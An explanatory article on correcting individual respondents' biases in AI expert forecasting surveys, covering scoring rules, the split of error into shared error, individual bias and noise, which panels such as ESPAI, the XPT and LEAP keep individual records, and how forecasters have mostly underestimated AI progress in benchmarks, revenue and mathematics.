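# Recalibrating individual respondents in AI expert surveys using their past forecasts

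## What does it mean to recalibrate a survey respondent?

AI expert surveys ask researchers and other specialists to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. The public usually sees one figure for the whole panel, such as the year by which the panel gives machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything. That figure combines hundreds or thousands of individual answers, and some of the respondents have made earlier forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Recalibrating a respondent means using those earlier forecasts to estimate how the person tends to err, then adjusting the person's new forecasts to correct for it.

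Recalibrating a survey respondent means adjusting their forecasts without their involvement. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, give the example of an investor who believes that a financial adviser is systematically biased and adjusts the adviser's estimates before acting on them. Training the adviser to forecast better is a different approach, and psychologists have found it hard to do. Most of the evidence on recalibration comes from geopolitics and economics, and it is unclear how much of it applies to AI.

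### How a forecast becomes a score

The simplest forecast is the probability that an event happens by some date. The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts for such forecasts since June 2025, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040.

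The usual measure for such an answer is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the median expert, who said 60 percent, scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. A quarter of the experts were below 30 percent and a quarter were above 81 percent. Answers of exactly 30 and 81 percent would score 0.49 and about 0.04. Someone who says 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline. (Han and Budescu use a version that comes out twice as large, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.) Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

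When the outcome is a quantity, respondents can give quantiles. LEAP asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the best accuracy that any AI model will reach on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) in advanced mathematics. A 25th percentile of 60 means the respondent sees a one-in-four chance of a result below 60. Murphy and colleagues score these answers with pinball loss, which is the distance between the quantile and the outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the direction of the miss. For the 25th percentile, each point of overestimate adds 0.75 to the loss and each point of underestimate adds 0.25. These weights are reversed for the 75th percentile, and both are 0.5 for the median, so the loss there is half the distance.

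The third form is a year, and most of the headlines come from it. Respondents name the year by which they see a 50 percent chance of some milestone, often along with their 10 and 90 percent years. The best-known milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. An earlier survey had used the same name for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which introduced the stricter wording, notes that the looser definition should produce earlier dates. Anyone comparing one person's answers across surveys therefore has to check that the definition is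 the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) kept the original survey's definition for the panel sample it was following up but used a different one for its new sample.

A 50 percent year is harder to score. It is most naturally read as a median forecast of the arrival date, which an analyst can score by how many years it misses. But if the milestone has not arrived, the analyst cannot calculate the full error. At the end of 2026, a respondent who said 2020 is wrong by at least six years, while nobody can yet judge one who said 2060. The Brier score does not help at the stated date either, because a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone has arrived. Survey analysts get around this by fitting a smooth curve through each person's three points and reading off a probability for any date.

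The form of the question also changes the answer substantially. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group put the 50 percent point for HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The organisers do not know which version is more accurate. Each participant saw the same version throughout, so a respondent who got the fixed-years version could appear to have a lasting bias towards late dates that actually came from the questionnaire. Before attributing an error to a person, analysts need to compare that person with others who answered in the same form.

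### Calibration and the parts of an error

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about seventy happen. When forecasters give quantiles instead, about a quarter of outcomes should fall below their 25th percentiles. Experts are often poorly calibrated. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) starts from the finding that experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, so a correction may have to widen a forecast as well as shift it.

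A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin and forecasters who must give the probability of two heads. One who knows nothing about the tosses says 25 percent every time. Another, who sees the first toss, says 0 after tails and 50 percent after heads. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores are about 0.19 and 0.125. A third forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and says 36 percent every time. Anyone who has noticed this predictable error can correct it by subtracting 11 points. A fourth sees an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one, and swings between 0 and 50 percent. This forecaster's answers are right on average, but nobody can correct them because the direction of the next mistake is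 unknown.

In a survey there is one more thing to separate out, since respondents often miss in the same direction together. With error defined as the forecast minus the outcome, a respondent's error on a question splits into three parts:

error = c(question) + b(person) + n(person, question)

Here c is the shared error, which the whole panel makes on that question. The individual bias, b, is the part of a person's error that recurs across questions and differs from the panel's. The remaining error is noise, n. The table illustrates these parts with three invented respondents, who forecast the top AI score on four invented benchmarks. Each cell gives the forecast, with its error in brackets.

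| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Benchmark D | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 62 | 80 | 55 | 91 | |
| Ruth | 44 (−18) | 58 (−22) | 37 (−18) | 69 (−22) | −20 |
| Omar | 54 (−8) | 76 (−4) | 58 (+3) | 84 (−7) | −4 |
| Li | 58 (−4) | 64 (−16) | 46 (−9) | 84 (−7) | −9 |
| Shared error, c | −10 | −14 | −8 | −12 | −11 |

All three mostly guessed too low, by 11 points on average. Ruth's errors average −20, nine points below the panel average, so her individual bias is −9. Omar's is +7 and Li's is +2. The rest of the error in each cell is noise. For example, Ruth's −18 on benchmark A is the sum of −10 from shared error, −9 from her bias and +1 from noise.

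Separating bias from noise takes several questions. Ruth is eight points below the panel on benchmark A, but we can't tell from that question alone whether this is a habit or an accident. Satopää and colleagues call separating the two on a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". Even four questions would be too few in practice, because a short run of accidents can easily look like a habit.

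Economists use a similar split. *Microfounded Forecasting* (Gaglianone and Issler, 2014), a study of Brazilian inflation forecasts, begins with a standard version in which each error is the sum of a fixed bias for the respondent, a shock that affects everyone equally, and a remainder. The shock averages zero over time, so any lasting error of the whole panel is counted in the respondents' biases. In this version, Ruth's bias would be −20.

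Individual biases measured from the panel's average cancel out in that average. If an analyst adds 9 points to Ruth's forecasts and subtracts 7 from Omar's and 2 from Li's, the panel's mean forecast does not change. Omar's forecasts get worse, with a typical miss of 11 points instead of 5.5, because his relative optimism had been offsetting part of the shared error. Correcting individual bias alone can still help when different people answer different questions, or when a reader relies on only a few respondents. But when everyone answers every question, a plain average improves only if the analyst also removes the lasting part of the shared error, here 11 points.

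### Changing the answer or changing its weight

People often confuse two ways of using a respondent's track record. Recalibration changes the respondent's forecast, while track-record weighting leaves the forecast as stated and changes how much it counts in the combined figure.

Ruth is the least accurate of the three forecasters but the most consistent. Her average miss is 20 points, against 9 for Li and 5.5 for Omar, so any scheme that rewards past accuracy will give her less influence. But if the analyst adds back each person's average error (20 points for Ruth, 9 for Li, 4 for Omar), Ruth's typical miss on these four questions falls to 2 points, while Li's and Omar's fall to 3.5, which makes her the most accurate.

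Suppose that on a fifth benchmark Ruth says 50, Omar 70 and Li 62. The plain average is about 61. Weighting the forecasts in inverse proportion to past misses gives Ruth about 15 percent of the total weight and raises the average to about 64. Recalibration changes the three forecasts to 70, 74 and 71, which average about 72. A weighted average always stays within the range of the original answers, so weighting can't correct a panel whose forecasts are all too low. Recalibration can go outside that range, which also makes it riskier. The 2-point figure overstates the method's accuracy because it comes from testing the correction on the same four questions used to calculate it. If Ruth has since noticed her own caution and raised her forecasts, adding 20 points will overshoot. The correction will also overshoot if AI progress slows and the panel starts forecasting too high. Weighting is safer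 when past errors don't reliably show whether the next forecast will be too high or too low.

### Superforecasters

Much of the interest in track records goes back to a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in such contests. According to Murphy and colleagues, most qualified by finishing a year of the intelligence agencies' ACE tournament in the top 2 percent for accuracy. The parent company of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, also adds the site's most accurate forecasters to the pool.

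The superforecasters stayed accurate in later years of the tournaments, which suggested a way to judge long-range AI forecasts. If past scores identify people who go on forecasting well, an organiser could score AI experts on questions that resolve soon, then give more weight to the best of them on questions that will not resolve for decades. Murphy and colleagues name this as one possible approach, and their panel includes 60 superforecasters alongside 339 experts. So far they have carried over only the design of the tournaments, because the superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions.

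Selecting superforecasters is an extreme form of weighting, in which most people get a weight of zero. It involves no recalibration, and there is some reason to think from the tournament data that the difference matters. Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork, and the tracking of talent that produced the superforecasters each improved the geopolitical forecasts mostly by reducing noise. If AI forecasters are similar, the best of them will be better mainly because they make fewer erratic errors, and correcting the other forecasters for bias will not make their forecasts less noisy.

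### Why surveys report an equally weighted median

Most AI surveys use neither remedy. They commonly count every respondent equally and report the median answer. They use the median because a date can be only a little too early but thousands of years too late. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the report of an early survey whose answer menu ran from the year 2012 to 5000, the median 50 percent year for human-level machines was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The gap was much wider in the raw HLMI answers that Grace and colleagues had collected, which Adamczewski (2024) tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents who gave a 50 percent year, the median was 20 years away and the mean was 1,310.

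Grace and colleagues got their best-known figure, a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, by averaging the respondents' fitted probability curves rather than taking a median. Averaging the curves keeps one very distant date from dominating the result. Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very low confidence that it is an improvement, and both methods give every respondent equal weight.

Equal weights suit a survey meant to describe what a profession thinks, which was the early organisers' main aim. As Murphy and colleagues point out, the first surveys were not designed around questions that could later be scored, so the organisers also had no accuracy record to weight by. LEAP does weight its experts, but to make the sample resemble the group it invited, without regard to their accuracy.

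Evidence also supports this practice. Murphy and colleagues interpret the research on combining forecasts as showing that a simple median does quite well across many settings. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found with geopolitical data that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Accidental overestimates and underestimates offset each other, and each one affects the average less as more people answer. Averaging does not reduce an error that respondents share. If Ruth, Omar and Li had been three hundred people with the same habits, their average would still have been 11 points too low.

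## Which AI surveys and tournaments keep a record of each respondent's forecasts?

To correct one person's forecasts, an analyst needs several of that person's earlier answers to questions that have since resolved, along with other people's answers to the same questions to separate individual bias from shared error. A longer record helps average out noise. If the noise on different questions is unrelated, averaging over four questions halves it, and averaging over 38 cuts it to about a sixth. Few AI surveys offer close to 38 such questions. The organisers of the best-known survey did not set out to follow individuals, and the panel best suited to this kind of correction started only in June 2025.

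### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The fourth round took place in 2024, but AI Impacts does not seem to have published the results, which its *FAQ* on the survey's method lists as "coming soon".

For each round, the organisers compile a new list of people who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 they contacted a random half of the authors from two conferences, and in 2023 everyone they could reach from five conferences and a journal. Someone who publishes regularly may well have answered more than once, but the public data files are anonymised, so outsiders cannot link a respondent's answers across years.

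A single survey round also records few forecasts per respondent. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and gave each respondent four of them. If every set of four was equally likely, about 64 percent of pairs of respondents had no task in common. Because the two halves of the sample also got different question forms, fewer than one pair in five answered the same question in the same form. Each task drew around 250 answers, so an analyst can still estimate the shared error on a task, but four answers are too few to support a correction for one person.

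Scoring the answers is also hard, because the organisers counted a task as feasible if a lab with ample resources could get AI to do it in less than a year, even if no lab chose to. If no lab has tried, someone has to judge whether one could have succeeded in that time. Respondents had no financial reason to be accurate, since the $50 they received in 2023 did not depend on their answers.

These choices suit a survey of opinion. Asking each person a random subset of the questions lets the organisers cover many topics while taking only about fifteen minutes of each person's time.

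### Two attempts to find the same people again

In 2019, researchers wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 84 replied and that, after exclusions, the researchers could match 49 of them, or 14 percent of the original group, to their answers from a little over three years earlier. The matched respondents answered in the same form both times, so the comparison is fair. It shows how they changed their forecasts of HLMI, which moved later on average, but not how accurate those forecasts were, because HLMI had not arrived at either date.

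AI Impacts tried again in 2022, inviting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and giving them their old questions instead of a new random set, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). This design was much better for studying individuals because some of the nearer milestones from 2016 could be scored by then. That page reports no results from the matched panel and does not say how many people took part. Murphy and colleagues cite it as a matched-panel analysis, but the results seem never to have been published.

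### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, a forecasting tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and climate change.

Sources disagree about how many of the 169 were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. A social media post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second count is very probably right, because Grace and colleagues cite a figure for AI extinction risk from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 in the first count.

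By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A participant who answered all of them has a far longer record than anyone in the Expert Survey. But participants could skip questions, and only some of the questions were about AI, so their AI records are shorter. Participants also argued with teammates and could revise their forecasts, so their final forecasts partly reflect the team. Their initial forecasts are better for studying individual bias.

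The organisers planned from the start to keep individual records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a plan to compare accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the 2030 questions should show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk.

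According to a reader's comment under the announcement, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Former participants in the discussion said that taking part was a lot of work, and one had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast.

### One-year surveys and forecasting sites

The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and analysts can already score the forecasts. But all the questions came due in the same year, so a person who misjudged the pace of AI in 2025 probably missed many of them in the same direction. Analysts can't distinguish that single misjudgement from a lasting bias without results from later years.

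Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests, have both held tournaments on AI progress. Forecasters have accounts, so regular users can build long records. These records are hard to compare because users choose which questions to answer and when, and a forecast made a week before the deadline is much easier than one made a year ahead. Many users are also not AI researchers, so their records are weak evidence about the people who fill in expert surveys.

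### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP comes closest to providing the record of individual forecasts that recalibration requires. It had 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers plan to ask all of them five or six forecasting questions roughly every month for at least three years. By the eighth survey, in spring 2026, someone who had answered every survey would have faced 40 to 48 questions, many with several target dates.

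Murphy and colleagues designed the panel partly in response to the XPT. They expect panellists to answer all or nearly all of the questions, alone and only once. Hundreds of people answer the same question in the same month, which gives the overlap that the Expert Survey lacks. The questions vary slightly in form because the organisers have experimented with the default values on screen and the order of options. An analyst would need to know who saw which version.

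Panellists see the resolution criteria before they answer. For FrontierMath, the criteria name the body that reports the scores, exclude the hardest tier of problems, and explain what happens if the benchmark changes or its answers leak into training data. This removes many arguments about who was right, but forecasters can still misunderstand a question. The organisers had to drop one about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

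Where good outside data exist, the organisers use them to settle a question. Otherwise they plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value. Some questions are about the panel's opinion itself. One was what share of panellists will say in 2030 that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. Another, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Such questions are less useful for recalibration because a forecaster can score well by sharing an error that the panel still makes when it votes.

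Forecasts of how panellists will vote are easy to misreport because they are not quite forecasts of how AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to its description of the 2030 question.

Experts who complete every survey in a year get $2,000 and superforecasters get $1,000, with proportionally less for those who complete fewer. The organisers also award prizes for accuracy, using scores adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Answering an extra question can never reduce a person's chance of winning, which discourages people from skipping the hard ones. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top few can tempt people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe. An analyst could easily mistake this exaggeration for overconfidence.

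The organisers will also show panellists how accurate they have been and study whether this improves their later forecasts. If it does, corrections based on their old errors may overshoot.

Few of the forecasts have resolved so far. The first questions were due around the end of 2025, including one on the best FrontierMath score by 1 January 2026, but most target dates in the first three surveys are in 2027 or later. The organisers intend to identify the most accurate respondents and test whether accuracy on short-run questions is associated with particular long-run views. They expect much more precise answers as the 2027 and 2030 questions resolve, and do not seem to have published results for individuals yet.

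An outside record already exists for 832 people in the public sample, who could be matched to their forecasts on 24 short-term questions from an earlier project, on subjects such as the temperature in May 2025 and the price of Meta's shares. This shows that respondents can be linked to their past forecasts, but these forecasts are not about AI and none were made by the experts.

The table compares the sources.

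| Source | Linked identities | Resolved questions per person | Overlap between people | Dropout | Incentives | Data access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | New sample each round | About four tasks at most | Low: four of 39 tasks each in 2023 | 27% did not finish in 2022, 5% in 2023 | $50 in 2023, regardless of accuracy | Anonymised files for 2022 and 2023 |
| Recontacts of 2019 and 2022 | Yes | A few from 2016 | Low, as in the first survey | 49 of 352 matched in 2019; no count for 2022 | No accuracy prize reported | Group results for 2019 only |
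| XPT | Yes | Up to 38 by mid-2025, on several subjects | High, with gaps | 19% of superforecasters, 51% of experts | Rewards for accuracy and persuasion | Group results in reports |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | One round | Those about 2025 | High | Does not apply | Unclear | Unclear |
| Metaculus and Hypermind | Yes, by account | Varies widely | Users choose | Users come and go | Prizes in some tournaments | Sites hold the full records |
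| LEAP | Yes | Few so far | Nearly complete | About a third of experts and superforecasters by spring 2026 | Fixed pay plus accuracy prizes | Group results online |

### What anonymity and dropout do to a record

Anonymity prevents outsiders from correcting individual respondents' forecasts, but the organisers of the Expert Survey could probably build records for at least some respondents. They emailed each respondent a private link, and in 2022 they knew enough to give earlier respondents their old questions again. Publishing a code number for each person would let outsiders build such records without learning any names, although in a group as small as 49, a few career details might be enough to identify someone.

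Several LEAP panellists skip questions on which they have confidential inside information, so their records lack forecasts on some of the questions they know most about. People at the top AI labs were also underrepresented in the first survey, making up 18 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of respondents.

LEAP has kept most of its members. Murphy and colleagues report that 23 percent fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, but LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, which would make the drop about 18 percent at most. Participation fell by only 4 percent in the next survey. In spring 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the first survey, on AI's impact by 2040, and could match 264 experts and superforecasters to their earlier responses, about two thirds of the 399 who had taken part in any of the first three surveys.

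Every missed survey shortens a respondent's record and makes the estimate of their bias noisier. Dropout can also distort the bias estimates for the people who stay. Suppose Ruth, the most cautious of the three invented forecasters, had left after benchmark B. The panel's average error on C and D would then come from Omar and Li alone. Even with their forecasts unchanged, Omar's measured bias would fall from +7 to +4.5 and Li's from +2 to −0.5, so an analyst would start correcting Li in the wrong direction.

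This could have happened in the 2019 recontact. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, and they made up 14 percent of those who replied but 29 percent of those who did not. The difference was no longer significant once the analysts controlled for other characteristics, so it may be chance. When people do leave selectively, an analyst can reduce the effect by using only questions that everyone still in the panel answered, or by estimating the errors of questions and people together. Both methods need people to have answered the same questions, as they have in LEAP but mostly not in the Expert Survey.

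## How have AI forecasters as a group been wrong?

Since 2022, panels of AI forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, with the largest errors on mathematics and AI companies' revenue. But the shared error varies a good deal between panels and subjects. Respondents to the 2016 survey were about right on the milestones that had come due by early 2023, while AI Digest's forecasters for 2025 were close on some benchmarks but greatly overestimated public concern about AI. Correcting an individual's forecasts addresses only the error that the group doesn't share, so it matters how large the shared error is and whether it stays in the same direction.

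### Milestones from the 2016 survey

In a 2016 expert survey, some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that AI could do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the median answers six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could build a system to do it within a year, so Levermore scored the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. Ten of the tasks had become feasible by then, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts.

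The Brier score was 0.19, better than the 0.25 baseline. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would become feasible could have scored 0.21 by giving each task a 31 percent chance. So the respondents had some idea which tasks would become feasible first, but not a very precise one.

Levermore also tried moving every date by the same factor, in effect a single correction for the whole panel, but none of these shifts improved on the original answers. A factor of 1.2 gave a score of 0.21 with earlier dates and 0.25 with later ones. A factor of 1.5 gave 0.26 or 0.27 in either direction.

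The scores are rough because Levermore did not fit curves to the answers, so a task with a 10 percent chance at three years and a 50 percent chance at ten counted as 10 percent. The judgements about feasibility were also partly subjective, and Levermore's 90 percent range for the number of feasible tasks ran from seven to 15. If the number were 15, the respondents would clearly appear to have underestimated progress. The average also hides errors in both directions, because AI had advanced faster than respondents expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Other respondents in 2016 gave probabilities for ten years ahead, a date that passed in 2026, so analysts could now repeat the exercise on forecasts that need no rounding.

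### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the XPT made a much larger shared error. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their forecasts with AI results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), QuALITY (understanding long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

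| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four events happened, which is stronger evidence of error than a single surprise would be. If the questions had been unrelated, the chance of this would have been about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about one in 500 based on the experts'. But the questions are closely related, since faster progress in general would raise all four results. The chance of all four events happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad result. Even on this most generous reading, the chance was about one in 43 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and one in 12 based on the experts'. The superforecasters' forecasts were therefore very probably too low, and the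 experts' probably were too.

Across all 38 resolved questions on all subjects, individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend. The institute points out that the questions suited these rules, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

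### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey results are more mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed them question by question. In the table, a negative error means the median forecast was too low.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
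| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | −$14.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

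Two rows have a second starting value because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. About a third of the forecasters had answered before the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so the panel's median combines forecasts made with and without knowledge of o3.

Forecasters' written reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, many thought labs would avoid reporting high scores because a model good at hacking invites scrutiny. Others called the benchmark hard and did not extend its trend. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected labs to train directly for the test and scores to climb quickly to the ceiling. Epoch AI finds those arguments broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81 percent, because the models it has run have together solved 87 percent of the problems.

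Some of these errors depend on who measured the outcome and when. The OSWorld outcome was first reported as 66.3 percent, and the later revision to 72.6 percent doubled the panel's error. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Other models of the time might have done better, which would make that forecast too low as well.

The forecasters did worst on revenue. The organisers had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. From the right starting point, that growth would have led to about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold. A few forecasters may have confused annualised revenue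 (the current rate, scaled up to a year) with the year's total, but only two of the 33 who explained their answers clearly did.

Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models: 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as if they had said 50 percent each time. Their worst forecast was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where they doubted that models could give much practical help to people without expert training. A fourth rating, for persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category.

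These forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their small errors on FrontierMath and RE-Bench are therefore weak evidence of how accurately AI researchers in general forecast.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel so far

LEAP's newest surveys will take longer to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, which covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, which covers health, life expectancy and wealth. The institute does not seem to have published an accuracy report for the panel yet, but some separate forecasts can be checked against AI systems' results so far.

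In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing. But that score was based on only 15 problems, according to a note below the post, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three different problems.

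The median also hides wide disagreement. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent on the same test by 2030. Across LEAP's early surveys, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Correcting individual experts' forecasts could reduce only the part of the disagreement that recurs from one forecast to the next.

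Todd (2026), a LEAP panellist, recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he forecast AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel forecast. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, answering about half a year before LEAP's first survey, had been almost exactly right about the end of 2025. The error was therefore specific to LEAP's panel, and a correction estimated from LEAP would have made AI Digest's forecast less accurate.

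Todd gives two reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had been treating a rise in scores from 2 to 4 percent more like a rise from 10 to 12, but when scores grow exponentially, it is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20.

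The forecasts of time horizons are harder to judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it with 80 percent success. The best figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened in April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That exceeded the public's median but not the other two, so it did not yet show that the experts were wrong. By October, Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track, so the final figure looked likely to be well above the experts' median.

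LEAP's economic forecasts have also tended to be low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

An analyst can learn in July that a December forecast of a record score was too low, but must wait until December to learn that one was too high, because the record can still rise until then but cannot go down. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Any list of forecasts that AI has already passed will therefore exaggerate how much a panel underestimated progress, although the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for this to explain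 fully.

At least one LEAP forecast looks reasonable so far. In February 2026 the institute summarised the panel as expecting AI to surpass top human forecasters within a few years. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes this summary as a simplification of the full report. By July AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's benchmark, as de Neufville (2026) recounts in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

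Todd also ranks groups by how accurate their forecasts were over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly alone in being too optimistic, and only slightly so. What they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. The ranking is informal. The groups did not all answer the same questions, and company leaders chose what to predict, so the ranking is better evidence of the general direction of the errors than of the groups' exact order.

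### Famous mathematics problems

Todd cites AI Impacts' report on its 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. In October the company released results on 372 open problems, with full solutions for 63 percent and special cases for another 27 percent, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

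A median date that turns out to be 28 years too late does not by itself show that a forecast was miscalibrated. If a forecaster is well calibrated, half of all milestones will arrive before the years by which the forecaster gave them a 50 percent chance, and a tenth will arrive before their 10 percent years. Testing this takes many milestones. If a third of them arrived before their 10 percent years, the panel would clearly have been too confident that progress would be slow. The results of 2026 are closer to one very large surprise than to hundreds of separate tests, because much the same advance in AI's mathematical ability lies behind all of them.

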